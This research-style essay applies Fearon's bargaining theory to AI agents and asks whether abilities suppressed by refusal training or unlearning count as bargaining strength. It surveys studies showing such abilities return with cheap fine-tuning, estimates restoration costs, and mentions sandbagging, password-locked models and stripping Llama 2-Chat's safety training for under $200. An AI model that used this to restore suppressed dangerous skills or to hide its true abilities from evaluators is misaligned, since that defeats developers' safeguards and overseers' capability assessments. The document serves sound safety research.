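# Latent capability and realizable strength as signals in bargaining between AI systems

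## Bargaining between AI agents and what model weights could reveal

When two parties bargain over something that either could fight for instead, the terms they reach depend partly on how each would do in the fight. Political scientists developed this idea for states on the brink of war. Researchers have since applied it to AI agents, which are programs built around a trained model that pursue a goal over many steps, often on behalf of a person, a company or a government. A model can have abilities that its training has taught it not to use, so an agent's behavior may understate what it could do. Restoring an unused ability takes computing power, time and data, so it is unclear whether that ability should count as bargaining power. It is also unclear whether a counterpart would learn more about an agent's strength by examining the model itself than by watching how the agent behaves.

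DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" to mean any attempt to settle a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects. Two AIs might divide computing power among the people they serve, or negotiate the written specification for a successor model that both sides will train together. In DiGiovanni's sketch, each agent reports what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. If not, each falls back on its outside option, which could mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. The value of each side's outside option determines which deals are worth taking.

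### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is the usual reference for putting a number on the fallback. Suppose two sides, A and B, both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, B wins it with probability 1 − p, and each side loses c whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth p − c to A on average. This is A's reservation value, the worst deal A would accept instead of fighting. B's reservation value is 1 − p − c, so B would rather let A have any share up to p + c than fight. Every split that gives A between p − c and p + c leaves both sides better off than fighting, and political scientists call these splits the bargaining range.

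Suppose A has a p = 0.4 chance of winning a fight, and fighting uses up c = 0.1 for each side. A expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a fight, so it accepts nothing below 0.3. B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it concedes at most 0.5. Both sides would accept any share for A between 0.3 and 0.5. The range is 0.2 wide, which is the total amount a fight would use up. Changing p shifts the range up or down but doesn't change its width.

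Fearon illustrates the same point with two players dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each, and any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The result requires only a few fairly weak assumptions: the prize is divisible or the sides can make up the difference with payments, neither side is risk-seeking, and p has a true value, even if nobody knows it. The parameter c measures the cost of fighting relative to what a side stands to gain, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high c even if a fight would barely hurt it.

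The range alone does not determine where the deal will fall. In Fearon's simplest version, one side makes a final demand and the other can only accept or fight, so whoever makes the demand can push the other down to its reservation value. With the numbers above, A gets 0.5 if A makes the demand and 0.3 if B does. Strength is therefore only one source of bargaining power. But a higher p raises both ends of the range, so A gains from it whichever side makes the demand, and A would therefore like B to think p is high.

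### Why rational parties still fight

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, war between sensible parties looks like a mistake, and Fearon took this as the central puzzle. One explanation others had given was that the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7, while B thinks A's chance is 0.4. A holds out for at least 0.6 and B offers at most 0.5, so they can't agree on a deal. In general, no deal is possible once A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, here 0.2. When these costs are lower, a smaller disagreement is enough to prevent a deal.

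Fearon considers this only half an explanation. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he argues that two fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. A lasting disagreement therefore requires private information, meaning something relevant to the bargain that only one side knows. But both sides would gain from sharing what they know, because that would reveal the deals they are missing, so Fearon must also explain why they don't share it.

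Each side also wants a good deal, so it has a reason to lie, and this stops them. An example with the base numbers shows how the incentive to lie leads to fighting. Suppose A is either ordinary, with p = 0.4, or strong, with p = 0.7, and only A knows which. B makes one final offer.

- If B offers 0.6, A accepts whether it is ordinary or strong, and B keeps 0.4.
- If B offers 0.3, an ordinary A accepts and B keeps 0.7. A strong A fights, and B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

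Let q be the probability B assigns to A being strong. The low offer has an expected value to B of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.7 − 0.5q, which is more than a certain 0.4 whenever q is below 0.6. In that range B makes the low offer, and a fight follows if A is strong. B accepts this risk for the chance of a better deal, so a fight can happen even though neither side has miscalculated. Fearon proves a result of this kind for uncertainty about the other side's costs, and the same reasoning applies here to uncertainty about its strength.

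A strong A cannot convince B of its strength just by announcing it. An ordinary A would make the same announcement, since its share would double from 0.3 to 0.6 if B believed it, so B learns nothing. Fearon shows more generally that when making an announcement has no drawback in itself, the other side's demand and the risk of war stay the same whatever is announced. A signal carries information only if sending it has a drawback that would deter a weaker party from copying it. States have used troop mobilisations and alliance treaties as such signals, but these can themselves make war more likely.

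Bargainers may also be tempted to hide their strength. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once, so the two sides' estimated chances of winning added up to well over one. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. Russia, confident of its position, rejected one Japanese compromise after another. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate by talking. The Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

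Fearon's second main explanation is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal it will later want to break. This problem matters a good deal for abilities that take time to restore, but it can arise even when both sides know everything about each other, and the question here starts with what they don't know.

### From states to AI systems

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this framework to AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It drops Fearon's explanation that some prizes cannot be divided, because two countries that both trusted a war simulator could run it once and award a disputed territory to the simulated winner, with the same odds as a real war but none of the destruction. Fearon's remaining explanations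 are private information and the difficulty of making binding promises.

The simulator also shows how much a settlement depends on both sides agreeing on p. Clifton discusses a result by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay for cases where each side's strength is private and the costs of war are known. A peaceful settlement then exists only if those costs are large enough, because it has to compensate each side as though that side were as strong as it could be. In the example above, B can rule out a fight only by giving A 0.6, even if A is ordinary. Clifton adds that the sides may also disagree about how strength translates into odds of winning. A third party whom both trust could estimate the odds from public data, though the sides would have to agree on who that should be.

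*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists uncertainty about other agents' capabilities among the causes of costly and avoidable conflict. It suggests that general progress in AI may not remove this problem by default, because agents that reason better still have an incentive to conceal what they know.

Bargaining is harder still when the parties' capabilities are difficult to measure. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to estimate because there is no obvious way to turn a multiple-choice test score into a chance of winning a conflict, and because systems often behave unexpectedly outside test conditions. Goldstein is writing about war between humans and AI, and some of the argument is weaker when both sides are AIs, such as the worry that the two sides would analyse evidence in very different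 ways. But test scores would still be hard to convert into odds of winning.

Software, however, is easier to examine than an army. In *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, the Cooperative AI Foundation calls for research proposals on how access to an agent's source code, or the ability to probe the agent from outside, affects cooperation. Di Giovanni and Clifton note in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that earlier theory about programs that can read each other neglected private information, and they study agents that reveal it conditionally.

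Not everyone in this small field treats private information as central. DiGiovanni leaves it out of the 2026 model for simplicity, and does not expect it to change much about which measures against AI conflict look most promising. But a hidden ability may still affect how the prize is divided, and the arithmetic above suggests that the effect can be large.

### How a model can hold an ability it does not show

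In Fearon's model, strength is a single number, and each side at least knows its own. AI models complicate this because of how developers build them.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. Large language models have billions of them. In the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm shows the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. Predicting a chemistry textbook or computer code well requires something that works like knowledge of chemistry or code, and that knowledge ends up spread across the weights. The file that stores the weights contains only numbers, with no list of the model's abilities.

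Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. It costs far less than the first stage of training, and developers use it to turn a general text predictor into, for example, an assistant that follows instructions. In refusal training, a kind of fine-tuning, the developer collects requests the model should decline, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network, and trains the model to refuse them. Unlearning goes further, using training to try to remove particular knowledge or an ability from a finished model. A developer might train the model to do badly on texts about a dangerous subject, or to scramble its internal activity when the subject comes up, while preserving its performance on everything else.

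An ability can survive refusal training because the training algorithm changes weights only as far as it must to improve a score, and that score depends on the model's output. A modest change that detects signs of a forbidden request and steers the output towards "I can't help with that" is enough for a full score. Once the model refuses, the mechanisms that would have produced the answer no longer affect the score, so removing them would not improve it. Removing them would often make the model worse at other tasks. For example, finding a security hole in a program takes much of the same knowledge as fixing one, so destroying the first ability would lower the model's score on the second.

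Unlearning tries to remove the mechanism behind an ability, but the developer still has to judge success by some measurement, usually the model's answers to a set of questions. A model can fail all the questions while much of what produced the right answers remains in the weights, damaged or disconnected. Researchers have repeatedly restored abilities that refusal training or unlearning had suppressed, often with little further training.

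An ability of this sort is a latent capability if the model does not show it but someone could restore it with far less effort than teaching it to a model that never had it. The definition needs this comparison because almost any model could learn almost anything with enough training, so without it every model would have every latent capability. The opposite of latent capability is expressed performance, which is what the agent is seen to do in tests, in use or in bargaining.

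A model may perform poorly because it never had the ability or because training suppressed it. Elicitation, the process of getting a model to show its full ability, may also have failed because the testers asked in the wrong way. Or the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability when tested. These causes look much the same from outside, so a counterpart that sees only the model's behaviour has to guess which one applies.

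### One agent and two estimates of its strength

Suppose two companies share a data centre and dispute its computing capacity. Each has an AI agent to negotiate for it. If the talks fail, both sides will try to take control of the machines, and the agent that is better at attacking and defending computer systems will win. Agent A has mediocre scores on the standard tests of that skill. B's side uses these scores to estimate A's chance of winning at 0.4 and prepares to offer A between 0.3 and 0.5 of the capacity.

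Then B's side brings in an inspector, a human or AI that examines another agent's weights or behaviour to judge its strength. The inspector studies A's weights and finds a strong skill at attacking networks, which A's developer had suppressed with refusal training before release. If that skill were restored, A would win with probability 0.7. Which number should B use?

One view is that the weights show A's real power. The test scores reflect how A's developer trained it to behave, and the developer can reverse that with more training. A's side already has the underlying skill, which was expensive to acquire. On this view, B should bargain as if p were 0.7 and expect A to refuse anything below 0.6. B should also trust the inspection over the tests, since an agent can fake a poor performance more easily than it can rearrange its weights.

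The other position holds that only the strength A can use in time counts. Restoring the skill has a realization cost, which covers the compute, time, data and access needed to turn a latent capability into one the agent can use. An agent in ordinary use cannot retrain itself, so someone who controls the weights has to do it, on hardware that A's side may not have while the data centre's capacity is in dispute. If the work takes three weeks and the fight over the data centre ends in one, A fights with the skill it showed in the tests. On this view, the relevant measure is A's realizable strength, the strength it can reach within a stated budget and before a stated deadline. The weights alone do not determine whether that is 0.7, 0.4 or something in between.

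Neither Fearon nor Clifton argues for either position over the other. Fearon wrote about states, and the machine-learning work on suppressed abilities mostly concerns the safety of releasing models. The dispute appears only when the two are read together, but it affects which deals both sides prefer to fighting. At 0.4, those deals give A between 0.3 and 0.5, and at 0.7 they give A between 0.6 and 0.8. These ranges do not overlap, so if A's side bargains on the first view and B's side on the second, they could end up fighting over the data centre even though both have the same inspection report. By Fearon's reasoning, fully rational parties would disagree like that only if one of them still knew something the other did not. For example, A's side might have a reserve of rented hardware on which it could retrain the model over a weekend, which examining the weights would not reveal.

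## Capability that weights hold but the model does not show

In the data-centre dispute, B's inspector reported that A's weights hold a strong skill at attacking networks. That skill counts as latent only if A is much closer to having it than a similar model that never learned it.

For that comparison, let R be the effort needed to restore the ability in this model to some stated level, and let T be the effort needed to teach it, to the same level, to a model of the same size and general training that never learned it. The ability is latent when R is far below T. We can't tell from R alone whether an ability is latent. If A picks up the skill from a million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), either the skill was already in the weights or it is easy to learn, and we need to know T to tell which.

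### Finding a model that never learned it

T is harder to measure than R because it needs a second model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) identified this as a weakness in tests of unlearning. Researchers often counted how many fine-tuning steps an unlearned model needed before it could answer the forbidden questions again. But they had no reliable figure for how many steps a model without the knowledge would need, so they could not tell from the count whether unlearning had hidden the knowledge or removed it.

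The cleanest remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the relevant data and then give it the same fine-tuning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are compact models that represent facts as links between entities. Doing it for a large language model would require running the longest stage of training twice, so most studies use a substitute.

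Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that test scores from before fine-tuning can't distinguish a latent ability from an absent one, because both can start from exactly the same score. They propose measuring how much information a model has to absorb from its fine-tuning examples before it performs well. The model trains on n examples in order, and just before each one the researcher records −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the right answer, measured in bits. A confident correct answer adds almost 0 bits, and a coin-flip guess adds 1. Excess description length, or EDL, is the total minus n·L, where L is the finished model's average number of bits per new example.

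Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, at 1 bit per answer, and finish at 0.1 bits per answer. The first drops straight to 0.1 bits after 5 questions, so its total is 5 + 99.5 = 104.5 bits. The finished model would use 100 bits on all 1,000 questions, and subtracting that leaves an EDL of 4.5 bits. The second drops after 800 questions, so its total is 800 + 20 = 820 bits and its EDL is 720 bits. The two models have identical scores before and after training, but the second had to take in 160 times as much information as the first.

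*Bits That Count* applies EDL to several families of language models and reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked much of what the model could do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures elicitation by the number of weights adjusted, and reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed as much as half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

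EDL does not measure the total effort needed to bring out a capability, though. Its value depends on the training method, and someone still has to find suitable examples and run the training. Some of the early improvement may also come from learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from acquiring the ability itself.

### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

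Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) come close to measuring R and T side by side in *Beyond Data Filtering*, although they were testing a safeguard and don't use these terms. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and compared four ways to produce a model that lacks knowledge of biology.

One model trained on everything and then went through RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. Two others trained without the biology articles. One had a "weak" filter that removed only articles labelled as biology, and the other had a "strict" filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment, the subjects most likely to contain stray biology. The fourth model used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the method that Shilov and colleagues propose. It trains on the biology articles, but most of what it learns from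 them is confined to a small reserved group of weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on text that was half biology, until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model trained on all the data.

| How the model came to lack biology | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
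| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The strictly filtered model is the closest in this experiment to a model that never learned biology. With it as the reference, T is 92 million tokens and R for the RMU model is 13 million, so restoring biology took about a seventh as many tokens as teaching it. The full training data held roughly 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The filtered model needed about two thirds of that to catch up, and the RMU model needed about a tenth.

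The SGTM model had learned biology, but after the deletion, teaching it the subject again took as much training as teaching a model that had never seen it. So whether an ability is latent depends on what is in the weights now. If B's side discovers that A was once trained on network attacks, it still has to find out how much of that training survives.

This measure is crude, because a model that predicts biology text as well as an ordinary model does may still be unable to do biology. Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small to give meaningful results on direct tests of dangerous abilities.

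Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a similar comparison on medical knowledge, with models of up to 1.8 billion weights. They used document filtering, which drops whole articles about medicine, and token filtering, which picks out the medical words and phrases inside every article. Token filtering either leaves those words visible but stops the model from learning to predict them, or blanks them out. After the most thorough token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

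The same study also applied RMU, an unlearning method, to a model and measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with medical words blanked out, but only 1.5 times fewer than the model trained with document filtering. The RMU model's medical skill therefore looks strongly latent compared with the first model and hardly latent compared with the second. The word-blanked model seems the better reference, since a document filter lets through a good deal of medicine scattered across other articles. Still, an inspector who calls a skill latent ought to name the reference model.

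Before any fine-tuning, the RMU model was substantially worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. A counterpart that judged these models by their behaviour would have ranked its medical knowledge lowest, although that knowledge took the least fine-tuning to restore. The difference in the fine-tuning required also grew with model size, so it may be larger in the models people use as agents, but those are far bigger than any that Rathi and Radford trained.

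*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest filtering experiment of this kind. The researchers removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, about 8% of the total under their stronger filter, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

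O'Brien and colleagues caution that ten thousand steps isn't many in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to run a hundred can probably run thousands. They suspect that good training data would be harder to get than compute. If so, T could mostly reflect the difficulty of getting data for some skills, and a side that already had the data could easily teach the skill even to a model with no trace of it.

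### Recovering facts without teaching them

Deeb and Roger found a way around the missing reference that works for facts. To determine whether information was still in the weights, they defined its removal as zero mutual information between the answer and the weights. For example, if unlearning has removed the knowledge of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the weights should look the same as they would have if the other year had been correct.

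No one can check directly whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights, so the researchers tested whether the model could recover facts without being taught them again. They assembled sets of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, in which knowing some helps little in guessing the rest. They applied unlearning to all of the facts in a set, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The fine-tuning didn't include the held-out facts, so correct answers about them had to come mostly from the weights.

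For knowledge from the first stage of training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Stronger unlearning made little difference. In one test, even after RMU had reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated material to 25%, fine-tuning still brought back most of the supposedly forgotten facts.

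As a control, they also invented names and birthdays, fine-tuned an untouched model on some of them, and tested it on others. Its best accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 31.2%, so practice with this kind of question doesn't produce the right answers by itself.

Knowledge planted by fine-tuning seems to be easier to remove than knowledge the model already had. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left less than 35% of the accuracy recoverable. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar difference in models that handle images as well as text. They compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning procedure, the planted knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the older knowledge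 declined much more slowly.

Their explanation is that planted facts are fairly isolated, so unlearning can reverse the step that added them, while knowledge from the first stage of training is tangled up with other things the model needs. A skill like network attack would come largely from that first stage, so the 88% figure is probably more relevant, and experiments with planted abilities may make removal look easier than it is.

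Deeb and Roger say that their method doesn't extend to skills, which aren't lists of independent facts. Learning half of what there is to know about programming helps with learning the other half, so no one could tell whether a model was recovering that other half or learning it for the first time. For the abilities that matter most in a conflict between AI agents, the only available test is to compare R with T, which requires a reference model that is hard to find.

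### Why unrelated training can restore an ability

Fine-tuning a model on harmless text sometimes restores suppressed knowledge that the text doesn't contain, which researchers call benign relearning. O'Brien and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on a forbidden subject, quickly lost its effect, while the filtered models knew no more about biological threats than before. The Wikipedia text is unlikely to have taught either kind of model the answers, so the recovery is very direct evidence of latent knowledge.

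The reason for this relearning is less clear. The usual explanation was that text on a related subject revives the knowledge, so text about wizards would bring back knowledge of Harry Potter. Yoon, Hong and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) that the apparent advantage of on-topic text came partly from how an earlier benchmark, BLUR, ran its tests. BLUR gave each model one pass through its fine-tuning text, but the sets of text differed in size, so some models got more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps and recorded its best result along the way, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as text about the characters.

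Some researchers propose that when fine-tuning brings back unlearned knowledge, the form of the training sentences matters more than their subject. They took a model that had learned about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and then asked for those ten authors' full names. Fine-tuning on name questions about other authors, worded in the same way, brought the missing names back. Fine-tuning on different questions about the same ten authors did much less, and in one setting had no effect. Rewording the material in many different ways before unlearning it made the names much harder to recover, as one would expect if ordinary unlearning mostly suppresses a particular form of answer.

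The evidence for this is good within its setting, but the author names were planted by fine-tuning, and knowledge added that way may behave differently from knowledge the model learned earlier. Sentence form also can't easily explain what O'Brien and colleagues saw, since plain Wikipedia prose looks nothing like a multiple-choice question about pathogens.

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked at the weights themselves in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. That is impractical in a large language model, so they used tiny two-layer networks that learn logical formulas. A formula consists of several clauses, each of which is true when a certain group of inputs is on. A researcher can read from the weights which clauses the network has learned. They erased one clause using three methods, then trained the networks only on the other clauses.

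- Gradient ascent, which runs the training process backwards on the unwanted clause, left the weights pointing in almost the same direction as before. The clause returned in 46% of cases.
- Subtracting a "task vector", the change in weights that comes from extra training on the clause, also left them close to the original. The clause returned in 83% of cases.
- Distillation trains a student network to imitate the old one using only permitted data. The student's weights bore little resemblance to the original's, and the clause never returned.

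When a clause did return, the weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during the erasure, which would not happen through random drift. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the network stores different clauses partly in shared features, so training on the surviving clauses pulls those features back towards where they started. It is not yet known whether large models work the same way.

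Their results also show a limit of comparing training effort. Training directly on the erased clause restored it after a median of 7 passes through the data following gradient ascent, and after 17 in the distilled network, which roughly approximates a network that never learned the clause. By this measure alone, the clause looks only mildly latent, even though its encoding is almost intact. When something is quick to learn, relearning it can't save much training. This hardly matters in bargaining, because an ability that any rival could quickly learn gives nobody a hidden advantage.

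Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) offer a more general theory in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, though it concerns trained behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, and they don't test it on forgotten facts. They calculate how each fine-tuning step changes the probability of a desired kind of answer, and split that change into two parts. A "driving force" pulls the model towards the new training data. A "rebound force" pushes against the model's current state, and is stronger when earlier training has narrowed the range of answers the model gives.

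The theory predicts that training a behaviour leaves a trace even after later training has weakened it, so training the same behaviour again should work faster than the first time. Huang and colleagues found this in experiments on safety training and on the emotional tone of answers. Here the model is its own reference, and the first round gives T while the second gives R. The derivation assumes that the way one example affects another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, which is plausible for short runs and less certain for long ones.

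### Hard cases for the definition

The clearest examples of suppressed skills are ones that researchers hid on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models that show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. R is close to zero for anyone with the password, but others need a different way to elicit the skills, which may be difficult. *The Elicitation Game* tested several methods on models with hidden abilities, and only fine-tuning brought out the ability on a coding task.

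R therefore depends on who is trying to elicit the skill. In the data-centre dispute, A's developer may know exactly how it suppressed the network skill and how to reverse the change, while B's inspector has to work it out. A's strength in a fight depends on how hard the skill is for the developer to restore, so an inspector that found it hard to elicit can't conclude that A's side would too.

If a developer filtered out the training data for a skill and the filter worked, the skill is not latent in the model. A's side might still be able to teach it, perhaps quickly if it kept the filtered data. But that depends on A's data and compute, and studying A's weights would not reveal it. B's side could teach its own model the same skill if it had the same material.

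Filtering also seems to work better for some abilities than for others. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with attempts to filter out toxic text, which did not reliably produce models that resisted toxic behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents and fails for general tendencies. An agent might therefore readily try to attack a network without knowing how.

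Some skills come back only in part. R and T refer to a stated level of performance, and the effort needed can rise steeply with that level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap, while closing 95% of it required adjusting thousands or tens of thousands.

The value of a partial recovery depends on the task. Recovering 88% of one's accuracy on separate questions is nearly a full recovery. But if an attack has ten steps that must all work, and the restored model gets each one right 88% of the time, the whole attack succeeds only about 28% of the time. If the restored skill raised A's chance of winning the data centre from 0.4 to only 0.55, instead of the 0.7 that B's inspector had in mind, both sides would prefer any deal that gave A between 0.45 and 0.65 to fighting.

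Outside tools can make a model appear to have latent knowledge that it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a test of 1,000 questions about biological threats that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract. Both their filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The filtered models could still read and reason, so they needed only the text. By the definition, their success is not evidence of latent knowledge of the subject, because a model that never learned it does just as well with the same help.

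An agent that can search a good library of network-attack techniques may fight much better than its weights alone would suggest, so an inspector that examined only the weights would underestimate the agent. But B's side could take that strength away by cutting off access to the library, which would not remove a skill stored in the weights.

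## What it takes to turn latent capability into usable strength

An agent's realizable strength is the highest strength it can reach with a budget b before a deadline d. The budget covers everything its side can put into the work, including chips, training examples, skilled staff and access to the weights. Changing nothing is always an option, so realizable strength is never lower than the agent's current strength. A larger budget or a later deadline can raise it but not lower it, because the same plans remain available.

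Suppose again that agent A has a 0.4 probability of winning the fight for the data centre as it stands, and 0.7 with its network skill restored. The chances below are invented to illustrate how much can depend on who A works for.

| Who A works for | Chance of winning a fight in one week | Chance of winning a fight in two months |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, which has spare chips and kept the data it used to suppress the skill | 0.7 | 0.7 |
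| A company that downloaded A's weights and must collect its own training examples | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| A company that rents A through an online service | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An inspector who examined A's weights would write the same report in all three cases.

AI developers already make judgements of this kind when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected descriptions of possible attackers from twelve developers' safety policies. The AI company Magic gave an unusually specific description of someone with the talent of a computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute. Other policies mention only "well-resourced" actors, and several describe no attacker. Zhang proposes that evaluators state six things about an attacker in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the subject,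 organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These profiles are meant for outsiders who might misuse a model, but an inspector would need much the same list to judge what a bargaining opponent could do with its own model.

### The cost of the training run

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × weights × tokens operations. For each token, the model uses about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the training algorithm uses about four more to work out how each weight should change.

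For the number of tokens, the best available figures are the ones Shilov and colleagues measured for biology: 13 million to restore it after unlearning, and 92 million to teach it to a strictly filtered model. In a model with 70 billion weights, these would require:

- 6 × 70 billion × 13 million ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to restore the subject
- 6 × 70 billion × 92 million ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations to teach it

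A modern AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. One chip would need a little under four hours for the first job and about 27 hours for the second. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, assume that renting an H100 costs $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, the first job would cost about $10 and the second $70 to $80.

These figures are rough. The token counts come from a model about 275 times smaller, and nobody knows whether they carry over to a large one. They also cover only the biology text, which Shilov and colleagues mixed with an equal amount of other material, so the full run would take about twice the compute. A single H100 doesn't have enough memory to hold a model of this size, let alone retrain all of it. In practice, the job would run on a dozen or more chips, or use a method that trains a small set of added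 weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Spreading the work over 16 chips would cut the four hours to about 15 minutes if coordinating the chips took no time.

The estimate can be compared with one real case. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of compute. That cost is of a similar order to the estimate, though the comparison is loose because they were removing refusals rather than restoring lost knowledge.

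Restoring the subject would cost about $1,000 even if the estimate were a hundred times too low. This is very little compared with the value of a data centre, so compute will often be the smallest obstacle to restoring an ability. Donoway and colleagues likewise suggest that an actor with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability. But the cost estimate assumes that A's side already has suitable training text and knows how to use it.

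### Good examples

The best-known example of a cheap improvement is s1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned an existing open model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, puts its cost at a few tens of dollars. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. The recipe also works for medical reasoning, where *m1* (2025) used it to train a model with 7 billion weights in minutes on eight H100s.

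Muennighoff and colleagues think that the model had already learned to reason in its first stage of training, and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. If so, reasoning was a latent capability in that model, though they had no reference model to confirm this.

The few tens of dollars also don't cover most of the work of preparing the examples. The researchers first gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had one of Google's Gemini models write a solution to each. They then dropped questions that were badly formatted or that two smaller models could already answer, and chose 1,000 of the rest to cover many subjects and favour long solutions.

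This selection mattered a great deal. Trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples instead, the model solved 11 of the 30 problems. With examples chosen only for variety of subject, it solved 8, no more than before training. With all 59,000 examples it solved 16, but the training took 394 chip-hours. A side that doesn't know which examples are good can partly compensate with more compute, at least when it has a large pool of examples.

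The pool itself came from a stronger model. A's side could likewise train A on a stronger model's demonstrations of network attacks. One reason to do this rather than send the stronger model into the fight is that A's side may be able to query that model but not control it. For example, it might rent the model through an online service whose owner could cut off access as soon as a conflict began. Copying the skill into A beforehand would remove that dependence. If no stronger model has the skill, or its owner won't let it demonstrate, A's side has to find human experts to write the examples or let A learn by practice.

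### Learning by practice

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Nobody has to write out a good solution, as long as there is a reliable way to recognise one. Attacking networks suits this method fairly well because a program can check whether the attacker got into a test machine.

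Very small changes to a model can be enough to make latent capability usable. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 adjustable numbers added to a model with about 7.6 billion weights. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%, and imitation generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. They suggest this is because imitation makes the model learn the irrelevant details of a worked solution along with the relevant ones, while a score of right or wrong carries very little information, all of it about success.

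The gain was less complete on harder problems. Training 13 numbers raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all its weights raised it to 55.2%. The researchers note that models of this family may have seen similar problems in their first stage of training, which would make the skill easier to bring out.

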